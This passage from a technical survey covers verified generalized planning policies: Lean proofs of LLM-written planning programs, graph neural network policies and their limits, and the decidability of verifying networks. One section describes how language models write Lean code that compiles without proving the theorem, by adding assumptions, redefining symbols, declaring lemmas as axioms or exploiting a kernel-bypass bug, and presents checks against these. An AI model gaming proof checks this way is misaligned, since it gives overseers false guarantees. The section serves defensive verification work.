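For each domain, the model first translated the strategy into a Lean program. If Lean rejected the program or VAL found an error in its plans for six small problems, the model received the error and tried again. Ten of the 13 programs passed on the first attempt, and the other three passed after one correction.

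In the basic method, the model then writes the whole completeness proof at once. If Lean reports an error, the model regenerates the whole proof, up to six times. This succeeded in seven domains. In the other six, the model first responded that it couldn't give a complete proof at once because the proof was too complex and needed too many lemmas.

For these domains, Stein and colleagues used an iterative method inspired by *APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), which turns a model's rough proof into a complete one by repairing its parts. The model writes a sketch that states all the lemmas the proof is likely to need, some of which may be unproved. The system then adds the declarations to the file one at a time. When Lean rejects one, the model revises it and can add further lemmas, keeping everything Lean has already accepted. The process stops if repairs to the same declaration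 fail six times in a row. The system accepts the theorem only when it depends on no unproved lemma.

The iterative method succeeded in five of the six remaining domains, which brought the total to 12 out of 13.

| Domain | Method | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Declarations it wrote for the proof | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | basic | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | basic | 3 | 7 | 12 |
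| Hiking | basic | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Grippers | basic | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Delivery | basic | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Logistics | basic | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | basic | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | iterative | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | iterative | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | iterative | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Spanner | iterative | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | iterative | 45 | 66 | 54 |
| Transport | iterative | no proof | – | – |

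The times cover writing the program and the proof, but not the work people did beforehand. Earlier automatic proofs handled simpler cases, such as clearing a single block or Logistics with one vehicle.

Spanner and Logistics each needed 46 declarations, but Spanner took 36 exchanges and Logistics only three. This is probably because deliveries in Logistics are largely independent, so a proof can show that one delivery works and repeat the argument for the others. In Spanner, the last steps depend on everything the man picked up earlier.

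Transport is the one domain without a proof. Trucks with limited capacity deliver packages over a road network, so a proof has to show, among other things, that the program finds a route in every valid network. The program solved all the easy and medium test problems from a 2023 planning competition. It may well be complete, but the evidence still comes from test results, as it did for the earlier Python programs.

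Rovers is the only one of the 13 domains without a manual proof in the 2025 study. None of that study's Python programs solved more than 60% of the Rovers test problems, so there was no successful program to analyse. The new result therefore does more than formalise an existing argument. But it doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy alone, because people had checked the pseudocode first.

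The success rate also depends on the choice of domains. The 13 come from the 17 in the 2025 study. Stein and colleagues left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, and Beluga because language models struggle to find a general plan for it. They left out Minigrid and Visitall because it isn't straightforward to specify which instances are solvable, which makes the theorem hard to state.

### Proofs that compile without proving the theorem

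Language models sometimes write Lean code that compiles but does not prove the intended result. Stein and colleagues identify three ways this can happen and use four checks against them.

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem changes | The model adds an assumption, or redefines a symbol so that the same text means something else. | Reject custom notation and macros, and require the theorem exactly as written. |
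| The proof assumes what it should prove | The model declares a difficult lemma to be an axiom. | Allow only Lean's standard axioms. |
| The proof bypasses the kernel | The code exploits Lean's programmable features or a bug. | Rebuild the complete file from scratch and run Lean's separate proof checker on it. |

The first row covers two of the four checks. In Spanner, for example, adding the assumption that there are no nuts would make the theorem easy to prove but useless. Redefining the symbol for "and" could have a similar effect without visibly changing the theorem, so comparing the text exactly isn't enough.

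The axiom check is simple because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved a theorem, permits three axioms. These are general principles of logic, such as the axiom of choice.

Bypassing the kernel is a real risk. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success even though no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Developers have since fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by trial and error to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

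The final recheck is particularly important for the iterative method, which compiles the proof piece by piece to save time. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, such a recheck protects against errors in how Lean manages the kernel's records and against code that deliberately bypasses them. Checking the proof cannot confirm that the formal theorem means what was intended, and the manual notes that the recheck is meaningful only if it does.

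### When the constraints are wrong

In this method, whether the theorem means what was intended depends mainly on the validity constraints. If they are too broad and admit an unsolvable instance, the model can't prove the theorem, which wastes time but doesn't produce a false guarantee. Constraints that are too narrow or contradictory are more dangerous because they make the theorem easier to prove.

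Suppose someone sees a few Spanner examples in which all the spanners lie at the last location before the gate, and writes this into the constraints. A program could then send the man straight to that location to pick up the spanners and on to the gate. Its completeness theorem would be true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the theorem would not apply to an instance with a spanner anywhere else, where the man would walk past that spanner and might reach the gate with too few.

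An invariant can narrow the class in the same way, because valid initial states must also satisfy the invariants. For example, no action in Spanner puts a spanner down or makes a used one usable again, so the model could prove that every action preserves the statement "no usable spanner is at the shed". If the model used this statement as an invariant, the theorem would exclude every instance that starts with a usable spanner at the shed, even if the user wanted to include those instances.

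If the constraints contradict each other, no instance satisfies them, and the completeness theorem is true of any program, including one that always returns an empty plan. For example, someone might add a constraint that every location links to a next one, forgetting that the corridor ends at the gate. Because the corridor is finite, following these links must eventually lead back to a visited location, but the constraints already forbid loops.

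Such errors occur in practice. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five collections of formal mathematics problems and found 398 defects that a program could certify, including false statements, unsound axioms and assumptions that nothing can satisfy. One problem assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain sequence, but Lean could easily prove that one was. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

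The six small problems in Stein and colleagues' method provide some protection. VAL checks the program's plans against the original PDDL files regardless of the constraints, so an empty plan would fail. But the tests can't show that the accompanying proof applies to even one instance.

One way to rule out contradictory constraints is to prove in Lean that one concrete instance satisfies all of them. Detecting constraints that are too narrow takes more work. One can run the problem generator many times and check whether each instance satisfies the constraints. A failure would show that the constraints are too narrow, but a finite number of successes can't prove that they aren't.

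Language models can also compare a formal statement with its description in words. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Its warnings are therefore useful for choosing what a person should read first. For benchmark domains, that person can compare the constraints with the generator's code, but a real task may have no generator.

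## How well do neural policies generalize, and why do they fail?

The policies described so far are rules or programs, which people can read and sometimes prove correct. A neural policy is a large collection of learned numbers, which is harder to read and prove correct. Researchers accept this because a network builds its own features during training, whereas the logical methods choose features from a pool that grows exponentially with the complexity, or length, of the expressions allowed. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) report in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* that formulas for the distance to the goal seem to need features of complexity 22 in Logistics and 49 in Blocksworld, well above D2L's usual limit of 8.

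### How a network reads a state

Ståhlberg and colleagues use a graph neural network (GNN), which passes messages between objects. It takes a state s and returns V(s), roughly the number of moves left to the goal. Under the greedy policy, the agent computes V for every state it could reach in one move and goes to the one with the lowest value.

The input is the set of true atoms, plus goal atoms such as clear_g(A). The network stores a vector of 64 numbers for each object and updates all the vectors 30 times. Each update is a layer:

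1. For each true atom, a small network takes the vectors of the objects in the atom and computes a message to each of them.
2. Each object's incoming messages are merged by taking, roughly, the maximum at each of the 64 positions.
3. Another small network computes the object's new vector from its old vector and the merged message.

In symbols, if fᵢ(o) is the vector of object o after i layers,

fᵢ₊₁(o) = U(fᵢ(o), agg{m(q, o) : q is a true atom containing o}).

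Here U is the updating network and agg is the merging step. For an atom q = p(o₁, …, oₘ), the message m(q, oⱼ) is the j-th part of Mₚ(fᵢ(o₁), …, fᵢ(oₘ)), where Mₚ is the message network for the predicate p. After the last layer L, a readout turns the vectors into one number:

V(s) = R₂(Σₒ R₁(f_L(o))),

where R₁ and R₂ are two more small networks.

In a tower with C on B, B on A and the goal clear(A), the atom clear_g(A) can mark A as the target in the first layer. In the next, on(B, A) can pass the mark to B, and then on(C, B) can pass it to C. The readout can count the marked blocks above A to get the feature n. The block-clearing policy needs 2n moves, plus one if the gripper is full, so a network that computed this number of moves would solve the problem. The network has to learn this function, and training may or may not find something equivalent.

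The same weights can be applied to any number of objects because the domain fixes the predicates, and each predicate has one message network. A new block adds another vector, and a new atom adds another use of an existing message network. Maxima and sums accept any number of inputs in any order. A network trained on seven blocks therefore returns a value for a state with 17,000 blocks, although the value may be wrong.

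Action Schema Networks, which Toyer and colleagues developed from 2018 to 2020, alternate between layers for concrete actions and layers for concrete atoms. All actions from the same schema share weights, so these networks also accept instances of any size. Geffner and Bonet note that the layers still limit how far information travels, which the designers partly offset by adding inputs derived from an ordinary planner's heuristic. In 2024, Rossetti and colleagues instead trained a GPT-2 model with about 83 million parameters for each domain to write out a plan one token at a time. The model's vocabulary fixes the maximum number of objects before training, and its input limit of 2,048 tokens excludes some domains.

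### Two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how far a network's output is from what its designers want, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Ståhlberg and colleagues compare two losses for non-goal states:

L₀(s) = |V(s) − (1 + min V(s′))|

L₁(s) = max{0, (1 + min V(s′)) − V(s)}

The minimum is over all states s′ one move away. Both losses also have terms that keep V(s) between the true shortest distance and twice that distance, and goal states should have value zero.

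If L₀ is zero on every training state, V is exactly the shortest distance to the goal. L₁ is less strict and is zero whenever some next state has a value at least one lower. V then works like D2L's countdown labels, and the greedy policy reaches the goal, perhaps by a longer route. However, training only makes the loss small, whereas D2L's solver must satisfy its formulas, so a trained network has no guarantee even on its training instances.

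The network generalized better when trained with the less strict loss, L₁, solving all 20 Blocksworld test instances, compared with none when trained with L₀. Ståhlberg and colleagues expected a difference of this kind because finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-hard, while finding any plan is easy.

### Results on larger instances

These are the results with L₁, with sizes given as numbers of objects:

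| Domain | Training size | Test size | Solved, avoiding visited states | Solved by the greedy policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Delivery | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gripper | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Miconic | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Visitall | 4–16 | 25–121 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Spanner, two-way corridor | 6–33 | 22–320 | 30 of 41 | 24 of 41 |
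| Reward | 9–100 | 225–625 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Total | | | 243 of 269 | 209 of 269 |

In four domains, the greedy policy solved every instance without help, and its plans were close to the shortest possible. On 35 Miconic instances, it used 1,170 moves in total, while the minimum was 1,164.

The two results columns differ because one uses cycle avoidance, where the agent remembers every state it has visited and moves to the best unvisited one. This can hide a poor policy. In Logistics, the plans found this way were almost ten times as long as the shortest ones, and without cycle avoidance the policy didn't solve a single instance. The Spanner results come from an easier version of the usual domain, in which the man can walk back and there are no dead ends.

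An actor-critic method trains a critic, which estimates how many moves the current policy needs from a state, together with an actor, which assigns a probability to each possible next state. When a move turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that move more likely. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner tested this method on ten sets of problems in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first presented in 2023). For example, they trained on Blocksworld with 4 to 7 blocks and tested with up to 20, and trained on Gripper with at most 9 balls and tested with up to 50.

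The policy solved 192 of 220 test instances when the agent always took the most probable unvisited state, and 179 when it sampled the next state from the actor's probabilities. A variant that considers every possible next state in each training step solved 193 and 173, respectively. Both versions solved all 49 Blocksworld instances with either method, but Logistics was again a problem. The first version solved only 3 of the 22 Logistics instances when sampling. It solved 17 when avoiding visited states, but its plans were about 77 times as long as necessary where the minimum length was known.

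### States that a network cannot tell apart

The policies fail on Logistics mainly because these networks are limited in what they can express. The Weisfeiler-Leman procedure illustrates the limit by colouring the objects in a state. Objects with the same basic properties start with the same colour. In each round, every object gets a new colour based on its old one and the colours of the objects it is related to. If two states end up with the same colours, every GNN of this type gives both states the same value, since its messages carry no more information than the colours.

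The procedure distinguishes exactly what a certain logic can express. This logic, called C₂, is first-order logic with two variables and counting, which is also roughly the limit of the feature grammar behind D2L and GENEX. C₂ can express "x has at least five red neighbours". It can't define the relation "key k fits lock l" if the state lists only the shape of each key and each lock, because the definition

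∃s (KEY(k, s) ∧ LOCK(l, s))

involves a key, a lock and a shape at once.

In an example from Logistics, two cities have the same layout, and each has an airplane and a truck carrying one package. In one state, each package's destination is in the same city as its truck, so the trucks can make both deliveries. In the other, the destinations are swapped, so both packages have to fly. In both states, every package is in a truck and has a destination, and every city contains one truck and one destination. If all objects start with the same vector, every message is the same in both states, and so is V. To tell the states apart, the network would have to follow a package to its truck and the truck to its city, then check that the package's destination is in *that* city.

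(The 2022 network fills half of each starting vector with random numbers to break such ties. That can help for instances of a fixed size, but Ståhlberg and colleagues still attribute the Logistics failure to C₂.)

Experiments support the theory. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that GNNs learned general optimal policies where C₂ features were enough, but not where a policy needed three variables. Whether C₂ features are enough can depend on how the domain is encoded. A GNN can learn to steer a robot around obstacles if each grid cell is an object, but if the objects are the rows and columns, a plain GNN can compute only the distance that ignores obstacles.

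### How far messages travel

The number of layers sets another limit, since a message moves one step per layer. Suppose two towers have 100 blocks each and the target is at the bottom of one of them. After 30 layers, information about the target and information about the top block have each moved at most 30 blocks, so no vector in the tower combines the two. Lifting a block off either tower then produces the same collection of vectors, and the network gives both moves the same value. With more layers, the same problem occurs in taller towers.

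In Reward, where an agent collects rewards on a grid with obstacles, the nearest reward in a large test grid can be too far away. Long corridors cause the same problem in the two-way version of Spanner.

In the actor-critic experiments on the original Spanner, which has dead ends, the policies failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. The limits of C₂ don't explain this failure, since C₂ features are enough to recognise the dead ends. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that training sampled too few dead ends, because a version of the method that computed exact values for all the training states solved every test instance.

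### Repairs

One fix is to add the missing information to the state. In the actor-critic experiments, an extra atom recording whether a package was already in the right city raised coverage in Logistics to 91%. Coverage reached 100% when the training objective also changed from minimizing the number of moves to maximizing the chance of reaching the goal without entering a cycle.

Extra atoms also helped the value-based policies. They raised coverage in Logistics from 17 to all 28 instances, but only with cycle avoidance; the greedy policy alone solved 4. For long corridors, Ståhlberg and colleagues added atoms for the transitive closure of some relations, which connect distant objects directly. In Spanner, a network without these atoms solved 12 of 36 instances, and the best network with them solved all 36, with or without cycle avoidance. The drawback of adding atoms is that a person has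 to work out what the network is missing.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, changed the input so that this is less necessary. Their network stores a vector for every pair of objects, and artificial "triangle" atoms let the pairs (k, s) and (s, l) send messages to (k, l). If s is the shape of both key k and lock l, the vector for (k, l) can record that the key fits. Storing a vector for every triple would be more powerful, but 50 objects form 125,000 triples and only 2,500 pairs. To limit the number of messages further, the network includes a triangle only if k and s appear together in some true atom, and s and l do too.

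| Domain | Plain network | Pair-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Visitall with separate coordinates | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grid, with keys and locks | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rovers | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Vacuum | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The Logistics result is impressive because training used 2 to 5 cities and the tests had 15 to 19. In Vacuum, where several robots can each reach different places, coverage didn't change, but the average plan shrank from 215 moves to 9 because the plain network had been reaching the goal more or less by accident. Results on Gripper got worse, probably because the extra messages slowed training. A version with every possible triangle is more expressive in theory, yet it solved only 15 of the Logistics instances. So a network has to be easy enough to train as well as expressive enough. All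 of these tests used cycle avoidance.

### Lookahead and search

By 2026, researchers were testing neural policies on much larger problems. The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition has ten domains with 90 test instances each, including a Blocksworld instance with 488 blocks.

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent jump several moves at a time. A short search from the current state keeps a state only if it contains something new, such as an atom that hasn't been true before in that search. To keep the search small, the method ignores most details of an atom when deciding whether it is new. The network then scores all the states found, and the agent moves to the best one without backtracking. In Delivery, a search that doesn't ignore these details needs two jumps per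 package, however large the grid is.

The other method starts from the observation that an untrained policy rarely stumbles on a distant goal. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, therefore train with weighted A*, a search that can return to any promising option it has found so far. It scores an action a in state s by

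f(s, a) = g(s) + 2Q(s, a),

where g(s) is minus the number of moves made so far and Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of minus the number still needed. The search expands the option with the highest score. Its results improve the network, and the improved network guides the next search. After training, the agent can use the network as a greedy policy with no search at all.

The table compares both methods with LAMA, a strong conventional planner.

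| Domain | Lookahead policy | Greedy policy trained with search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Miconic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Satellite | 98% | 61% | 100% |
| Transport | 96% | 73% | 80% |
| Ferry | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| Rovers | 74% | 24% | 87% |
| Childsnack | 71% | 41% | 40% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 14% | 49% |
| Floortile | 0% | 20% | 17% |

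The lookahead policy solved 668 of the 900 instances, and LAMA solved 586. The lookahead policy's Blocksworld training instances had at most 20 blocks, and the greedy policy's had fewer than 30.

Lookahead also eases the C₂ limit, because the search handles the intermediate states of a jump and the network doesn't have to evaluate a choice at each one. On a separate set of 100 Logistics instances, the lookahead policy solved 97. This also depended on a new encoding, in which the network receives all the candidate states together, each described by how it differs from the current one. Lookahead with the older encoding, which processes each candidate separately, solved none, while the new encoding with single moves solved 70.

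For the network trained with search, adding search at test time had mixed effects. It raised coverage in Sokoban from 14% to 32% but lowered it in Blocksworld from 100% to 79% and in Spanner from 100% to 27%. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the declines to the largest instances having too many possible actions for the search, and to the network being better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing states far apart. A greedy policy only needs to rank the actions in one state. The low scores in Rovers and Satellite reflect the known limits on what a GNN can express.

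Solving all 90 Blocksworld instances is strong evidence that the policy solves every instance, but a proof would have to analyse the network itself. The lookahead results are also optimistic, because Aichmüller and colleagues ran five saved versions of the network on the test set and reported the best outcome. The tests barred the agent from returning to a visited state, so they don't establish that the policy would avoid cycles on its own. A policy that succeeds on large instances can also fail on small ones. When the researchers removed the information about search depth from the encoding, the Spanner policy solved 29 of the 30 hardest instances but only 27 of the 30 easiest.

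## Can a neural policy be verified for inputs of every size?

Proving that a neural policy solves every instance requires showing that a network with fixed weights chooses well in infinitely many states. Ideally, an algorithm would take any network and any property and determine whether the network has that property on every input. No such algorithm exists for graph neural networks (GNNs) in general. Algorithms do exist for some restricted types of network, and researchers can also design or guard a network in a way that makes a proof possible.

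### Why no algorithm works for every network

In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) study GNNs in which each node of a graph carries numbers and each layer adds up the numbers of a node's neighbours. A graph classifier then adds up the results for all the nodes and computes an output from the total. Sälzer and Lange prove the following theorem.

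*No algorithm can decide, for every graph classifier, whether some graph makes the classifier output 0.*

The graph may have any number of nodes. If 0 stands for an unwanted output, no algorithm can check every network for it.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles with a word at the top and a word at the bottom. The task is to lay tiles side by side, using each as often as necessary, so that both rows contain the same letters. Here is an example with three tiles:

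| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

Laying out tiles 1, 3, 1 and 2 produces aabbaaabb in both rows. But no algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. Sälzer and Lange turn each set of tiles into a network:

1. They represent a solution as a graph. Each row becomes a chain with one node per letter, and edges between the chains mark where the tiles begin. Extra nodes and labels keep track of the order.
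2. They write conditions that only such graphs satisfy. These are built from linear inequalities about a node's numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers.
3. They build the conditions into a network using the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1)) is zero if x ≤ m and positive otherwise. The network combines such terms into a total that is never negative and is zero only if the graph satisfies all the conditions.

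The network therefore outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the tiles have a solution. An algorithm that could check every network for such a graph would also solve Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can do.

### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem shows that no single algorithm works for all networks, but a particular network may still have a proof. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts either, yet Stein and colleagues have proved that particular programs solve every instance. An algorithm can also be sound if it sometimes answers "unknown", as some termination tests do.

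If some graph makes the GNN produce the unwanted output, a search through larger and larger graphs will eventually find it. Once the nodes and edges are fixed, the GNN becomes an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs, and algorithms can determine whether any labels produce the output. But if no such graph exists, the search never ends. No sound proof system can prove that absence for every network where it holds, because searching for graphs and proofs in parallel would then always give an answer, and the problem is undecidable.

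Sälzer and Lange also prove that an algorithm can verify node classifiers, which give an output for one chosen node, when there is a limit on how many neighbours a node can have. After k layers, the output depends only on nodes at most k steps away, and a tree of depth k can represent everything that affects it. There are finitely many tree shapes, so the algorithm can convert each into an ordinary network and check it. This covers graphs of every size, but it can take enormous computation. If each node has at most three neighbours and the network has 30 layers, like the one Ståhlberg and colleagues used in 2022, the largest tree has more than three billion nodes.

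The limit on neighbours suits a tower, where each block touches at most two others, but not Gripper, where a room can hold any number of balls. The 2022 network also adds up information from all the objects, as a graph classifier does.

### Which types of network are decidable

Since 2022, researchers have worked out more precisely which verification problems are decidable. They mostly study satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some graph contains a node that the network accepts. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, show that whether satisfiability is decidable depends on the activation function, which a network applies to the numbers it computes. Ordinary ReLU's output has no upper limit, while truncated ReLU caps it at 1.

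Truncation helps because it limits each node to finitely many values. Suppose the nodes start with zeros and ones, and all the weights are multiples of 1/10. Then every weighted sum is a multiple of 1/10, however many neighbours a node has, and truncation leaves only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The same argument applies to later layers, but with smaller fractions.

Satisfiability becomes undecidable if a layer can combine sums over the whole graph with sums over neighbours, even with truncated ReLU. Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* that it stays decidable if the two kinds of sum are in separate layers, as in the common design where only the final layer sums over the whole graph.

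These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) find that satisfiability is decidable for networks with this limited precision, even when a layer mixes both kinds of sum.

| Network and inputs | Is satisfiability decidable? |
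|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU, sums over neighbours | No |
| Truncated ReLU, sums over neighbours | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Truncated ReLU, both kinds of sum in one layer | No |
| Truncated ReLU, both kinds of sum in separate layers | Yes |
| Limited precision, sums over neighbours | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Limited precision, both kinds of sum | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Limited number of neighbours, any fractions as labels | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |

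PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME-complete problems are at least as hard, and they are provably harder than any problem in NP, the class that contains SAT. For networks with limited precision, the obstacle to verification is therefore the amount of computation. Chernobrovkin and colleagues reduce verification to an NP-complete problem by limiting the number of nodes, but their result then no longer covers inputs of every size.

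The last row of the table comes from *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed the proof idea. The digits of a single fraction can encode a simple computer's entire memory, so a graph can describe a very long computation even if no node has more than three neighbours.

None of this directly settles the question for neural planning policies. The networks in the table sum over neighbours in ordinary graphs, while the 2022 planning network takes roughly the maximum of the messages. An algorithm that covers all graphs would also cover impossible states, so someone would have to specify which states are valid.

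Proving a policy correct also involves more than one evaluation of the network. In a domain without dead ends, it is enough to prove that, in every instance, each non-goal state has a next state whose value is at least one lower, which is the condition behind the training loss L₁. Such a proof would only have to consider single moves, not whole runs, but it would have to compare the network's values on two different graphs.

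### Verification at a fixed size

With a fixed number of objects, a planning problem has finitely many states, so verification is possible in principle. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, check whether a policy can ever reach an unsafe state. In their version of Blocksworld, moves can fail, and a state is unsafe if there are too many blocks on the table. The method has three steps:

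1. Choose predicates, such as x ≥ 3 for a state variable x. All states that agree on every predicate form one abstract state.
2. Find the abstract states that the policy can reach. A transition leads from A to B if, in some concrete state in A, the policy chooses an action that can lead into B. A solver checks this using constraints that describe the action and every neuron.
3. If no reachable abstract state contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

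The method can raise false alarms, because a path through the abstract states may combine moves that no single run can make. It also needs many solver calls. To speed them up, Vinzent and colleagues let integer variables take fractional values, so that they can use a fast solver designed for neural networks. If the solver returns x = 2.5, they try again with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3.

The networks had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The method proved the policies safe from all start states in Blocksworld with six and eight blocks. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. Simulating the policy from every start state ran out of memory on both problems. Another approach, which checked all runs of increasing length, checked at most six steps in Blocksworld within 12 hours.

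But proving these policies safe doesn't show that they reach the goal, because a run that stops when the policy chooses an impossible action counts as safe. Each network also has a fixed number of inputs, so one trained for six blocks can't take a seventh. People supplied the predicates, although in a follow-up, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann use counterexamples to refine the abstraction.

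Proofs about whole runs remain difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy could choose an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs, from multi-step verification, which covers whole runs. Step-wise methods are the most mature, although the problem is NP-hard. Multi-step methods also have to model the environment, and their approximations become less precise as runs get longer. Only three of the methods the survey compares are multi-step, and none of the network types it lists is a GNN.

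### Why recursion makes a finite check enough

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) proved that a neural network was correct on inputs of every size by having it solve problems recursively. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which sees a small part of its input at a time and chooses which subprogram to run next. It learns from execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a correct program running.

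The original version adds two long numbers by looping over the columns of digits. The network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from one column to the next. After 1,000 columns, this memory may contain values that never occurred in training or testing.

The recursive version of the addition program handles one column, moves to the next and then calls itself. Each call starts with the memory reset to zero and takes a fixed number of steps. Each call depends on at most two adjacent columns, which can contain only finitely many combinations of digits, so every combination can be tested.

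Suppose the network passes all these tests. When it adds two numbers with n columns, it handles the current column correctly and calls itself on the remaining n − 1 columns with its memory reset. By induction, it handles those correctly too, until there are no columns left. A finite number of tests thus proves that the network correctly adds numbers of any length.

Cai and colleagues did this for four tasks. The recursive programs solved every test problem, and the check in the third column proved each of them correct for all valid inputs.

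| Task | Training examples | Problems in the finite check | Test results without recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with up to 3 digits | 20,181 | correct up to 5,000 digits |
| Ordering the nodes of a graph | 6 graphs with 5 or 7 nodes | 73 | correct up to 120 nodes |
| Quicksort | 4 arrays of 5 numbers | 1 | 3.3% correct for 30 numbers |
| Bubble sort | 3 arrays of 6 or 7 numbers | 1 | 0% correct for 9 or more numbers |

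For addition, the recursive and non-recursive versions both passed every test, but only the recursive version has a proof. Verifying quicksort takes only one array of ten numbers, because the network receives the results of comparisons, such as whether one number is less than or equal to another, rather than the numbers themselves. Sorting this array produces every sequence of observations that can occur.

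The finite check compares the network with a correct program that people already have. People also supplied the recursive traces and had to work out which observations can occur, and the proof has a gap if they missed any. Small design choices also matter, since an earlier version of quicksort generalized just as well but was too complicated to analyse. For inputs such as images, there may be too many cases to check, or even infinitely many.

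The same idea could apply to a planning policy that decides from a few coarse features. If a network for clearing a block received only whether the gripper is full (H) and whether the number of blocks above the target (n) is positive, it would have four possible inputs. Testing all four would reveal its entire behaviour, and the rest of the proof could proceed as for a policy made of rules. A GNN that reads the full state can't be tested this way because it has infinitely many possible inputs.

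### Guarding a network with a verified program

Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove something about a simpler program. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program that imitates a trained network and is provably safe. One of their examples is a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. From the angle η and the angular velocity ω, the program computes the control action

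a = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright, and a state is unsafe if the pendulum tilts by 90 degrees or more or its angular velocity reaches a similar limit. To prove the program safe, a solver looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system never leaves while the program is in control. If the proof fails, the search uses the counterexample to find a better program.

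The network may behave differently from the program, so the program's proof doesn't apply to it. Zhu and colleagues instead use the program as a shield. Before each action, the shield predicts the state that the network's choice would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead, and otherwise the program acts. The combined system is safe whatever the network proposes, provided the model of the environment is accurate. In the pendulum simulations the program never had to intervene, and across the experiments the shield typically added a few percent to the running time.

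The proof covers infinitely many pendulum states, but each consists of only two numbers, and the proof doesn't address a growing number of objects. This kind of shield also guarantees only safety, so the network could still run forever without reaching the goal.

A proven general policy could provide the missing guarantee. In a domain without dead ends, the network could act for a fixed number of moves and then hand over to a policy that solves every instance from any state. The combination would always reach the goal, and the network might shorten the plan, but this requires already having a proven policy.

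### What theory predicts for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, read a sequence of tokens. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) ask when a transformer trained to check short plans can also check longer ones. Given an initial state, a plan and a goal, the transformer decides whether the plan is valid. Conventional plan checkers such as VAL already do this reliably, so the interesting question is which domains allow a transformer to generalize.

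The answer depends on whether the transformer can compute which atoms are true by counting actions. In a well-formed domain, every effect of an action changes something, so an action can't make an atom true that is already true. For each atom, the transformer can therefore start with 1 if the atom was true initially and 0 if it wasn't, add the number of actions that made it true and subtract the number that made it false. Counting also works in delete-free domains, where actions never make an atom false.

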